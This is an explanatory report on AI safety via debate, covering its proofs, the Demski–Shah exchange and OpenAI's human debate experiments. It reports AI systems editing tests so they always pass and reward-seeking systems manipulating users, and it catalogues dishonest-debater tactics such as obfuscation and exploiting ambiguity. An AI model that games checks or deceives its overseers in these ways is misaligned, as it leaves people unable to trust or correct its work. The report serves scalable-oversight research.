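# Debate by recursive decomposition: breaking a disputed claim into parts until a judge can check one test

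## The oversight problem and the idea of arguing down to one checkable claim

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who knows less than either of them and picks the winner. At each step, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one disputed part of the argument, until the remaining question is small enough for the judge to settle directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the method. It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.

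### Where human approval stops working

Much of present AI training depends on human judgement of a system's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn good ratings. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how well a person can supervise them. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour, such as labelling a photograph, and the model can imitate it. For others, the person could not do the task but can recognise success, as when a robot turns a backflip. For harder tasks, the person cannot judge success either, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

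Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A person might judge an economic policy by looking at growth some years later, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. In practice, trainers use a quick measure that tends to go along with what they want, such as user satisfaction. A system that optimises hard for satisfaction scores may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, because a judge who cannot see the fraud rewards it as he would good work.

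Fairly ordinary work can be hard to oversee too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper with its code. Such a project involves many decisions with several defensible options, and the instructions leave out some of the requirements. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one, but someone who reads only the finished paper may be unable to tell whether it did. Automatic checks do not remove the problem. Li and colleagues point out that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the tests so that they always pass, and that in some cases the dishonesty then spread to settings unrelated to code.

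### The rules of the game

An obvious remedy is to have a second AI system point out the flaws. But the judge may be unable to assess the criticism either, since a supposed flaw can itself rest on a mistake, and so can the reply to it. Irving and colleagues let this exchange of criticism and reply run on until the judge knows enough to decide. In its simplest form the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
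2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

The judge also needs an instruction about what counts as winning, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." These rules don't require anyone to lie, but experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether it can convince the judge. This report calls the debater defending the correct answer the honest debater and the one defending a wrong answer the dishonest debater. The game is mainly a training method. The judge's verdicts supply the reward signal, and a trained system can answer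 without debating.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater that lies will tend to lose to an equally able opponent, and training to win will push both sides towards honesty. They say the claim is empirical and may be true in one setting and false in another.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had two search programs that could see the whole picture take turns choosing the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to announce at the start. The honest side won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the liar won a picture if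 any of the nine possible false digits fooled the judge. When the liar could leave its digit open and adapt during the game, the honest side's share dropped to 74.4%. So it matters a good deal that a debater commits to an answer early. The test also favours honesty because the liar could choose misleading pixels but could not forge one.

Human judges have weaknesses that a classifier does not. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worry that a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be impossible to beat. Whether the most convincing answer is also the most accurate depends on the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts questions such as the solution of a system of equations, where the two always match, with vaguer questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society.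 A debater can also mislead without lying. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the framing of truthful evidence can change how a person interprets it, even if the judge has enough computing power to verify each statement. Irving and colleagues would have the judge punish misleading conduct whenever the other side exposes it, but this helps only if the other side can get the judge to recognize that the conduct is misleading.

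### A disputed code change

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the narrowing with a pull request, a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it goes into a shared program. Suppose an AI system writes a large and complex one. A human expert could read all of it carefully, but doing so for every pull request during training would take far too long. In a debate, one AI system defends the change and another reviews it.

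The reviewer first claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the final value is correct. The reviewer then picks one step, a call to a function from a software library (code that other people maintain), and disputes the coding debater's claim about how that function behaves. The coding debater cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version running in production (the live system) differs from the documented one.

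The judge can now look up which version runs in production, which takes about a minute and requires no understanding of the pull request. The look-up alone does not prove that the function is broken, since a newer version of a library may treat this input as the old one did. It decides the debate only because both sides have left everything else undisputed and made their case depend on the version. To dispute the result, the coding debater has to argue that the difference between versions is harmless, and the debate then continues for another turn.

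### One path through the argument tree

The whole case for the pull request is much larger than this exchange and can be pictured as a tree, with the claim "this change is correct" at the top. Below it are the sub-claims that together imply it, perhaps one for each function in the change. Below each function are claims about what it returns on particular inputs, then the steps of each trace, then the behaviour of the library calls within a step. The tree continues down to its leaves, which are claims small enough for a person to check unaided. Decomposition means splitting a claim into sub-claims, and recursion means making one disputed sub-claim the subject of the next round, then repeating the process. If every claim depended on ten others and the tree went down five levels, it would have 100,000 leaves, and a debate would reach one of them in five steps.

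What the judge learns from that single leaf depends on how the debaters chose it. Suppose all the sub-claims must be true for the claim above them to hold. Then one false leaf is enough to reject the pull request, and the reviewer, which wins by finding one, has a strong incentive to pick the leaf most likely to be false. If that leaf turns out to be true, the judge has some reason to trust the unchecked leaves. A leaf drawn at random would give almost no such reason. With a single bug among 100,000 leaves, the judge would nearly always draw a good one and approve a broken program.

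The inference fails if either debater plays badly. If the reviewer attacks a function that works while the bug sits in another, the judge's check favours the coding debater and a faulty change passes. If the coding debater defends a sound change badly, the change loses. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a transcript in which one side wins is evidence for its answer only if we assume the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between strong players still gives a spectator some evidence about which move was better. They also propose putting copies of the same model on both sides, so that neither is much stronger than the other.

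The debaters must also stay on one line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali only had to beat Alaska, her original proposal. Human debaters can reasonably change their minds as they learn from each other, but here the rule stops a losing debater from starting again on another branch. For the same reason, a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, however many the opponent has made.

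That last rule suits a chain of reasoning better than a conclusion drawn from many weak clues, which one bad clue need not overturn. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often judge probabilistic arguments poorly. A dishonest debater can also build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate, so even a well-motivated reviewer cannot point to the specific claim that fails.

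### Whether hard questions come apart

A debate can reach a claim the judge can check only if the question breaks down into such claims. The assumption that hard questions split into steps people can check is called the factored cognition hypothesis. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, defines the underlying idea as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks." In a 2018 talk, Ought described a scheme in which each participant works on one question for perhaps fifteen minutes, sees none of the others' work except what comes with the question, and may pass sub-questions to other people.

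Arithmetic suits this scheme well, because anyone can split a long multiplication into shorter ones and add the results. The talk's hard case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has learned concepts and habits from solving the earlier exercises, and it is unclear how a series of strangers, each working for at most 15 minutes, could replace that. Barnes raised a related limit in the interview with Filan: a model's belief may rest on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training data, and a judge could check that only by going through the data.

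Decomposition can be worth doing even if the hypothesis does not hold in its strongest form. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is enough that people judge each part more reliably than they would judge the whole. The paper treats it as an open question whether they do so for the fuzzy research tasks that matter to AI safety. For now, the hypothesis is better supported in code and formal mathematics, where small steps have definite answers, than in work that depends on weighing evidence.

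Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in the same year as debate, relies on the same assumption but has no opponent. A person splits a question into sub-questions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer on its own, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. In debate, an adversary chooses which part to question, which Irving and colleagues see as an advantage when humans cannot find the right sub-question themselves.

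### What the judge does at the end

The small question at the end of the path, the final check, can take several forms.

- The judge can do a calculation. In a dispute over how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one number, which the judge tests for primality. (The next section gives the proof that such narrowing works under ideal conditions.) Checking a single logical step also belongs here. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and who can still confirm that a conclusion follows from three premises that both debaters accept.
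- The judge can read a quotation. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters argue in free text about questions on a story and quote passages as evidence. A genuine quotation settles what the text contains, though the passages around it may change its meaning.
- The judge can look something up, as with the library version. The same kind of check lets a judge deal with material too large to take in. If the question concerns an image of ten billion pixels or the contents of the whole internet, a debater can reveal the one region or the part of a page on which the two sides disagree.
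- The judge can give a judgement. This is the form that Li and colleagues assume when they have a person evaluate the last sub-claim, and it is the least secure. The 2026 paper on automated alignment gives as an example the question of how relevant a particular experiment is to deciding whether an AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of its own; on questions like that, experts may disagree. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, concedes that people might judge badly even after the debaters have zoomed in on the simplest disputed fact.
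- The judge can order an experiment. In the pull-request dispute the judge could have someone run the function on the disputed input, with the production version of the library installed, and see what it returns. The result would settle the reviewer's first accusation, though it would leave open how the function behaves on every other input.

Debaters must not be able to fake the result of the check, whatever form it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters arguing over whether a covered coin landed heads or tails. However long they argue, the debate is useless if nobody uncovers the coin.

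## Proofs that repeated halving ends in a single step the judge can check

Irving and colleagues proved that the honest debater wins when the final check is a calculation. For the proof, they replaced the human judge with a fast computer program and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The proof belongs to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies questions by the time and memory needed to answer them.

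### Four classes of question

Complexity theorists mostly work with yes-or-no questions and study how the resources needed to answer them, such as time or memory, grow with n, the length of the written question. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it is like 2ⁿ. A program counts as fast if its running time is polynomial.

- P contains the questions that a fast program can answer unaided, for example whether a given number is prime.
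- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers come with short evidence that a fast program can check. It may be very hard to find out whether a route shorter than 3,000 kilometres connects fifty cities, but anyone who sees such a route can add up the distances.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Whether the first player can force a win in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is such a question.
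- NEXP resembles NP, but the evidence for "yes" may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. Take a set of square tiles with coloured edges, and ask whether they can cover a floor of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ squares so that touching edges always match. For n = 40 the question fits on a page, but a plan of the floor would list about 10²⁴ tiles.

Each class contains the one before it. Most computer scientists believe that each is also larger than the one before, though nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P.

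Irving and colleagues match P and NP to the easier kinds of supervision. P corresponds to training a model to imitate people's answers, and NP to training it on their ratings.

### The theorem

Alice argues for "yes" and Bob argues for "no", taking turns making statements x₀, x₁, … about a question q. The judge is a fast program H that reads everything and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. With a single statement, the right answer is "yes" if there is some x₀ for which H(q, x₀) = 1, and the problems that can be decided this way are those in NP. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply, written ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀ before H. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer, using a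 number of statements polynomial in the length of the question.

The proof is short because it starts from a textbook result. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast program H such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

If the answer is "yes", Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on until H outputs 1. If the answer is "no", the formula is false, so for every opening by Alice, Bob has a reply after which she cannot force a win. In both cases, the debater with the right answer can win against any opponent.

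The idea predates AI debate. Li and colleagues trace it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, an abstract model of computing in which provers with unlimited computing power try to convince a polynomial-time verifier.

### Counting primes up to 20

The textbook result doesn't show how the debaters get from an enormous claim to a small one, which is the part of the argument that matters most for debate. Irving and colleagues illustrate this part by counting prime numbers. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's debate research in the second half of 2019, uses the same example with small numbers. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says there are nine.

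A debater who states a count must also state the counts for the two halves of the range, and these must add up to the original count. Since nine is wrong, at least one of the smaller counts must also be wrong, and the honest debater disputes a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues stop the example when the debaters are arguing over the numbers from 6 to 10. Two more halvings bring the dispute down to one number.

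| Range in dispute | Liar's count | True count | How the liar splits the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 5, and 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 from 6 to 8, and 1 from 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 9, and 0 at 10 |
| 9 alone | 1 | 0 | no further split |

The judge checks whether 9 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 3, and gives the win to the honest debater. The judge's only other work was four additions. The liar could have put the extra prime somewhere else, for instance by claiming five primes between 11 and 20, but then the debate would have ended at some other number that is not prime. If the first debater had given the true count of eight, the counts for all the smaller ranges could have been true too, and the opponent would have had no false count to pick.

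For 20 numbers this saves very little work, but the number of rounds grows only with the number of digits. Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, would take something like 10¹⁵ steps with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, while a debate takes 100 rounds and ends with one primality test.

### A trillion steps in forty rounds

The same method works for a computer program if each step has only one correct result. Suppose a program runs for a trillion steps, and the debaters agree on the contents of its memory at the start but not at the end. Alice has to state the contents at the midpoint. If Bob accepts her answer, they disagree about the second half, and if he rejects it, they disagree about the first half. Either way, the disputed stretch is now half as long, and they still agree on its starting state but not its final state. Alice then states the memory's contents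 at the midpoint of that stretch, and so on.

If a program runs for a trillion steps and each round halves the disputed stretch, that stretch is just under a billion steps long after 10 rounds. It is under a million after 20 rounds and under a thousand after 30, and after 40 the debaters disagree about a single step. The judge runs that step from the state both sides accept and sees who is right. A program a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds.

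Halving also explains the textbook result behind the theorem. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, and one that halts never repeats a state, because it would then loop forever. It therefore finishes within 2ᵐ steps, and m halvings reduce any dispute about it to one step. In the formula, Alice's midpoints correspond to "there is" and Bob's choices of a half correspond to "for every".

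The judge can read even less than this. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to look at. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one operation that he says is wrong. With about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one Bob means and three more for its two inputs and Alice's result. They prove that for every question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This count doesn't measure how hard each bit is to judge. Alice also has to write out the whole computation, and the debaters in the proof are again all-powerful.

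### When the midpoint is too large to describe

The midpoint protocol fails if the program's memory holds more than the judge could read in the entire debate. Alice can then describe a midpoint only in summary, and a summary fits many exact states. Barnes and colleagues show how a dishonest Alice can exploit this. After a couple of rounds, she has given only vague descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Many exact versions of the middle may follow from some version of the start, and many others may lead to some version of the end, even though none does both. Whichever half Bob attacks, Alice can claim she meant a middle state that makes that half correct. Bob would need exponentially many questions to establish which state she meant.

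The same thing can happen in the prime-counting debate. Suppose the liar says there are three primes up to 5 and two primes "between 5 and 10", making five. If "between" includes 5, the second count is true, because 5 and 7 are prime, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the addition is right but the second count is false, since only 7 is left. The liar wants to leave the meaning open until the honest debater has chosen what to attack. One request for clarification solves the problem here, but Barnes and colleagues also met some ambiguity that was much harder to remove when people debated physics.

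Their remedy is cross-examination. A debater may put questions to a copy of the opponent as it was at an earlier point in the debate, and then show the judge the answers. The copy has not seen which half came under attack, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit. For a long computation whose states are too large to describe, the honest debater proceeds as follows:

1. The liar opens with a false final state. From then on, the honest debater can question copies of the liar as it was at the opening.
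2. The questions ask for one bit at a time, such as the value of bit 5,000 of the memory after a billion steps. Both debaters are copies of the same model, so the honest one knows how the liar's copies would answer. If they give the same answer more than half the time for every bit, those answers amount to a complete record of the computation, though nobody has written it down.
3. The record leads to a false final state, so it must contain a wrong step somewhere. The honest debater finds that step and, in each round, disputes the half that contains it.
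4. When the debate reaches that step, it involves only a few bits, and the judge can read them all. If the liar states these bits as its copies would, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the liar changes one of them, the honest debater puts the question about that bit to several copies and shows the judge an answer that contradicts the liar.

If the copies answer inconsistently from the beginning, the honest debater can show the judge the conflicting answers.

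Without cross-examination, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. A program can find the best play by trying the possible transcripts one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. Each transcript has polynomial length because the judge has to read it. This search no longer works with cross-examination, where copies of a debater answer without knowing what happened later, because the best move then depends on what each copy can see.

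The floor tiles show how cross-examination reaches NEXP. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the tiles can cover the floor with all edges matching. Bob can ask one copy of Alice which tile lies on a certain square and a second copy which tile lies on the square beside it. If the copies answer consistently, their answers describe a complete plan of the floor. Since no correct plan exists, two neighbouring tiles must clash somewhere, and Bob shows the judge those two answers. If Alice is telling the truth, all her copies describe the same correct plan and Bob finds no clash. The judge checks one pair of tiles in a plan that would have had 10²⁴ entries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes this mechanism as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and making it commit to whether a proposition is true, and gives NEXP as the class that replaces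 PSPACE.

Barnes and colleagues suspect that this version of the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. A lying debater must keep its opponent, a copy of itself, from predicting its answers, but its own copies must give matching answers. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where partners must make the same move and cannot agree on it in secret. Training might therefore behave strangely even if the NEXP result is correct.

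### What the proofs assume

Both results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, the honest debater has to know which half contains the wrong count, and for the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ no real system could count either half. For this reason, Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Later proofs, described below, cover debaters with limited computing power.

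The proofs also assume that the judge never gets the final check wrong. Even a small error rate can do a lot of harm, because a liar can steer the debate toward a case the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge can test every number correctly except 91, which it takes for a prime (91 is 7 × 13). Whenever the range includes 91, the liar can overstate the count of primes by one and, at every split, assign the extra prime to the half that contains 91, leaving the honest debater no other false count to dispute. The liar would then win every such debate, even though the judge is right about nearly every number. Irving and colleagues think there is some level of judging ability above which only the strength of the debaters limits debate, but whether people are above it is an open empirical question.

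Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so that anything both sides accept counts as true. This assumption will sometimes be wrong, but they argue that training needs only to make honesty the best reply to any dishonest strategy, so it doesn't matter what the judge does when both debaters lie. They warn, however, that if the judge rewards only complete honesty, a model that lies a little less than before may get no credit for it, and may never learn to be honest.

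The last assumption is that the question can be split into suitable parts and that the debaters can find them. With prime numbers, ordinary arithmetic provides the parts. In general, Li and colleagues require both sides to agree in advance on a simple procedure that takes a claim, a list of sub-claims and a yes or no for each sub-claim. If the procedure accepts the list as a proper decomposition, it must give the right answer for the claim whenever the answers for the sub-claims are right. It may reject a valid decomposition that is hard to check. The simplest example answers yes for the claim only if every sub-claim is true.

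The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah separated two versions of this assumption in the comments on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The strong version says that a person can answer any question directly or split it into sub-questions and combine the answers. Iterated amplification needs this version because a person does the splitting. The weak version requires only that an argument tree exists in which a person can check each leaf, and can check each higher claim assuming the answers below it are right, without ever accepting a wrong answer. Debate needs only the weak version because the debaters find the tree. Shah's proof for this case resembles the one for primes. The honest debater states an answer along with the answers to its sub-questions, and the opponent must dispute one of them or concede. Each dispute moves the debate one level down the tree, until the judge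 checks a leaf and finds the honest debater right. If the debate's length is limited, every question must have a tree shallow enough for the debate to reach a leaf in time, which Shah thinks is presumably false.

### Demski's case for doing without the tree

Demski wanted an argument for debate that would still work if hard questions do not split into checkable parts. He starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong that if an outcome is terrible by human values, there is some way to explain why to a person. Demski calls this explanation a defeater. An AI system trained to produce defeaters might also produce convincing objections to good proposals, so he also assumes that every bad argument has a defeater. Bad defeaters can then be defeated, and the judge can assess each statement on its merits without keeping any part of a tree in mind.

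In his version of the game, which is not zero-sum, the judge decides after each turn whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, the player who made it gains one point and the opponent loses two. A player who concedes loses no further points. In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and proposes doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts, and the second concedes.

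The two-point penalty is meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability p, and an honest opponent always refutes a lie if it gets another turn. A convincing lie earns one point immediately. If being refuted cost one point, a lie would gain p points on average, so it would always be worth trying. With a two-point penalty, the average is 2p − 1, which is a loss if p is less than one half. Vojtech Kovarik, who had analysed debate in a similar way, disagreed about the payoffs, arguing that any departure from a zero-sum game could give debaters a reason to keep quiet about each other's flaws.

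Demski's claim for debate is also weaker than the 2018 theorem. In his game the judge mainly evaluates the first proposal, and the later rounds serve to expose dishonest arguments, so the natural comparison is with NP. He finds it odd that, in the PSPACE argument, the judge accepts a debater's claim about a huge computation until someone refutes it.

In the comments, Shah argued that Demski still relied on factored cognition, because if every bad argument has a defeater that the debaters can find, the chain of defeaters is a tree that the judge can follow. Demski replied that some correct answers have no supporting argument. If Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, "fish" is the right answer to what he ate that day, but no argument available today could show it. Shah eventually accepted that Demski's assumptions do not imply the weak version.

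Demski also found a gap in Shah's proof. A debater could claim that 2 + 2 = 5 and, when asked which step of the opponent's proof is wrong, say only that there must be an error somewhere and switch to a different argument. That argument can go on forever without reaching anything the judge can check, so the proof needs a rule that makes each side dispute a specific claim by the other. Shah thought that exploring both sides' arguments in parallel would also solve the problem, with about twice the work.

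Shah's criticism of the scoring was more damaging. A liar could open with a false claim, and the opponent might concede, because a true refutation could draw a convincing but dishonest reply and lose the opponent two points. Demski agreed that this was "really bad." Shah also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing defeater, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski then added a note to his essay conceding that he had given little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring.

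They did not settle what to assume instead. Shah held that at least some good arguments must have no convincing defeater. Demski was reluctant to go that far because he suspected that a sufficiently clever opponent could find something persuasive to say against any claim. He hoped that during training a persuasive lie would be harder to find than an honest refutation.

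## Experiments with human debaters and judges

The proofs assume a reliable judge, so trials with people are needed to measure how well real judges do. Language models in 2018 argued too poorly for a useful test, so the earliest trials also used people as debaters. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two debaters dispute whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Only the debaters see the photograph. They argue in ordinary language, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge.

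Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that a small rectangle marks the centre of its green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the photograph shows a dog, answers that the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about one pixel and Bob has run out of plausible explanations, and then Alice reveals that pixel. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, and the honest player usually won. But the game ends with a pixel, and nobody can dispute its colour once the judge has seen it.

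Barnes and colleagues made the first sustained attempt to run recursive debates with people on harder material, at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, and the work continued through 2020. They compared the problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong answers. Debate rules that let lay judges reward correct answers from human experts might also work for training AI systems, and rules that fail with human experts would probably fail with more capable systems too.

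### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems, from mechanics to relativity, that require careful understanding but little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the melted ice weighs as much as the ice cube did. The debaters had thought a good deal about physics, and the judges knew little about it.

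Good questions were hard to find because attentive judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters had to be reliably right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show how a slinky behaves, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. Other questions turned out to be underspecified when the researchers tried to argue for a wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it. The team later added a "question-definer", who knows no more physics than the judges and explains what the question means without seeing the debate.

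At first, the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They would then compare these judges' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and people who had read a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one. But the workers hurried through the task, so the team switched to better judges who could talk with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

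The researchers then replaced the statistical comparison with a target of judges picking the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown that. The target was also quicker to test, so they could revise the rules more often.

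### From free text to structured rounds

In free text, the dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of an argument. In a debate about a floating iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same after melting if the ice had an uneven density. The opponent pretended not to understand what "the density varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Barnes told Filan that closer reading would not have solved this. When two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the problem cannot tell which accusation to pursue, but the debaters can, so the rules should let them choose.

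By the end of 2019, the team had settled on these rules:

1. A round starts with a claim and an objection to it. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection.
2. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four supporting claims. Together with the statement it supports, the argument may take up 250 characters, about 40 words.
3. Both debaters write objections to each other's argument, also within 250 characters.
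4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
5. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which.
6. The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if neither side challenges an objection. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

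The judge can read earlier rounds for context but should focus on the last one. The researchers never worked out how much the judge should infer from a concession. They told judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have proved valid, but were fairly sure this was wrong. A liar with only a 10% chance of winning gains by making even a weak objection, as long as it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding.

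### How liars beat the rules

Structured rounds made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters found other ways to win. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes each failure and the change the team made in response.

One dishonest trick was to divide the problem in a misleading way and then make only true claims about the parts. With the ice cube, a debater could argue that part of the ice sticks out above the water and runs into it when it melts, so the level must rise. Both premises are true, so an honest debater who has to dispute one of them has no false one to choose. The argument fails because the ice shrinks as it melts, and the meltwater exactly fills the space the submerged part took up. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything stated in that round. The honest debater can make this question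 the subject of the next round. Rule 2 also helps, because honest debaters did worse when they could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when they also presented their own.

The rules also had to deal with sentences that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king. From 2020, the debaters argued about which of two answers to a question was better, so the judge no longer had to call a claim true or false.

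Ambiguous wording was harder to deal with. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces (pushes aside) more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water doesn't spill because the air bubble no longer displaces any. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the total displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. An honest opponent could try to explain the switch within 250 characters, but this did not work reliably.

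The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air inside it escapes.

The researchers could not copy a human debater, so they devised two substitutes. In the simpler one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about a term may go back to the round where it first appeared, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In the other, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question, which rewards debaters for leaving clear notes about what they mean.

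A dishonest debater could also stall. When the side that picked the next topic was chosen at random, the dishonest debater could return to the same question on every turn, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could check. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice of topic. Suppose a win earns one point and each choice loses a twentieth of a point. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach a flaw loses a fifth of a point and gains one for winning. A dishonest debater facing an honest argument has no flaw to reach and loses points with every choice. If neither side is willing to lose points to choose the next topic, the debate ends, and if both are, one of them is picked at random.

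The last group of changes concerned uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training a model to win as often as possible would then teach it to exaggerate.

Barnes and Christiano replaced the simple win with a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the highest average score for stating its real probability. Under a logarithmic rule, a debater that states 99.99% when its real probability is 98% gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, if the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, if it is false. The exaggeration therefore loses an average of 0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.09 points per claim.

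The debaters also needed a way to express that two claims cannot both be true. Suppose the liar's case depends on both A and B, and the honest debater knows that one of them is false but not which. If the honest debater gives each a 50% chance, the judge may multiply the two and conclude that the liar's case has a 25% chance of being right. Under the revised rules, debaters state the probability of each claim assuming the previous ones are true. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance and B a 0% chance if A is true, so the chance that both are true is zero.

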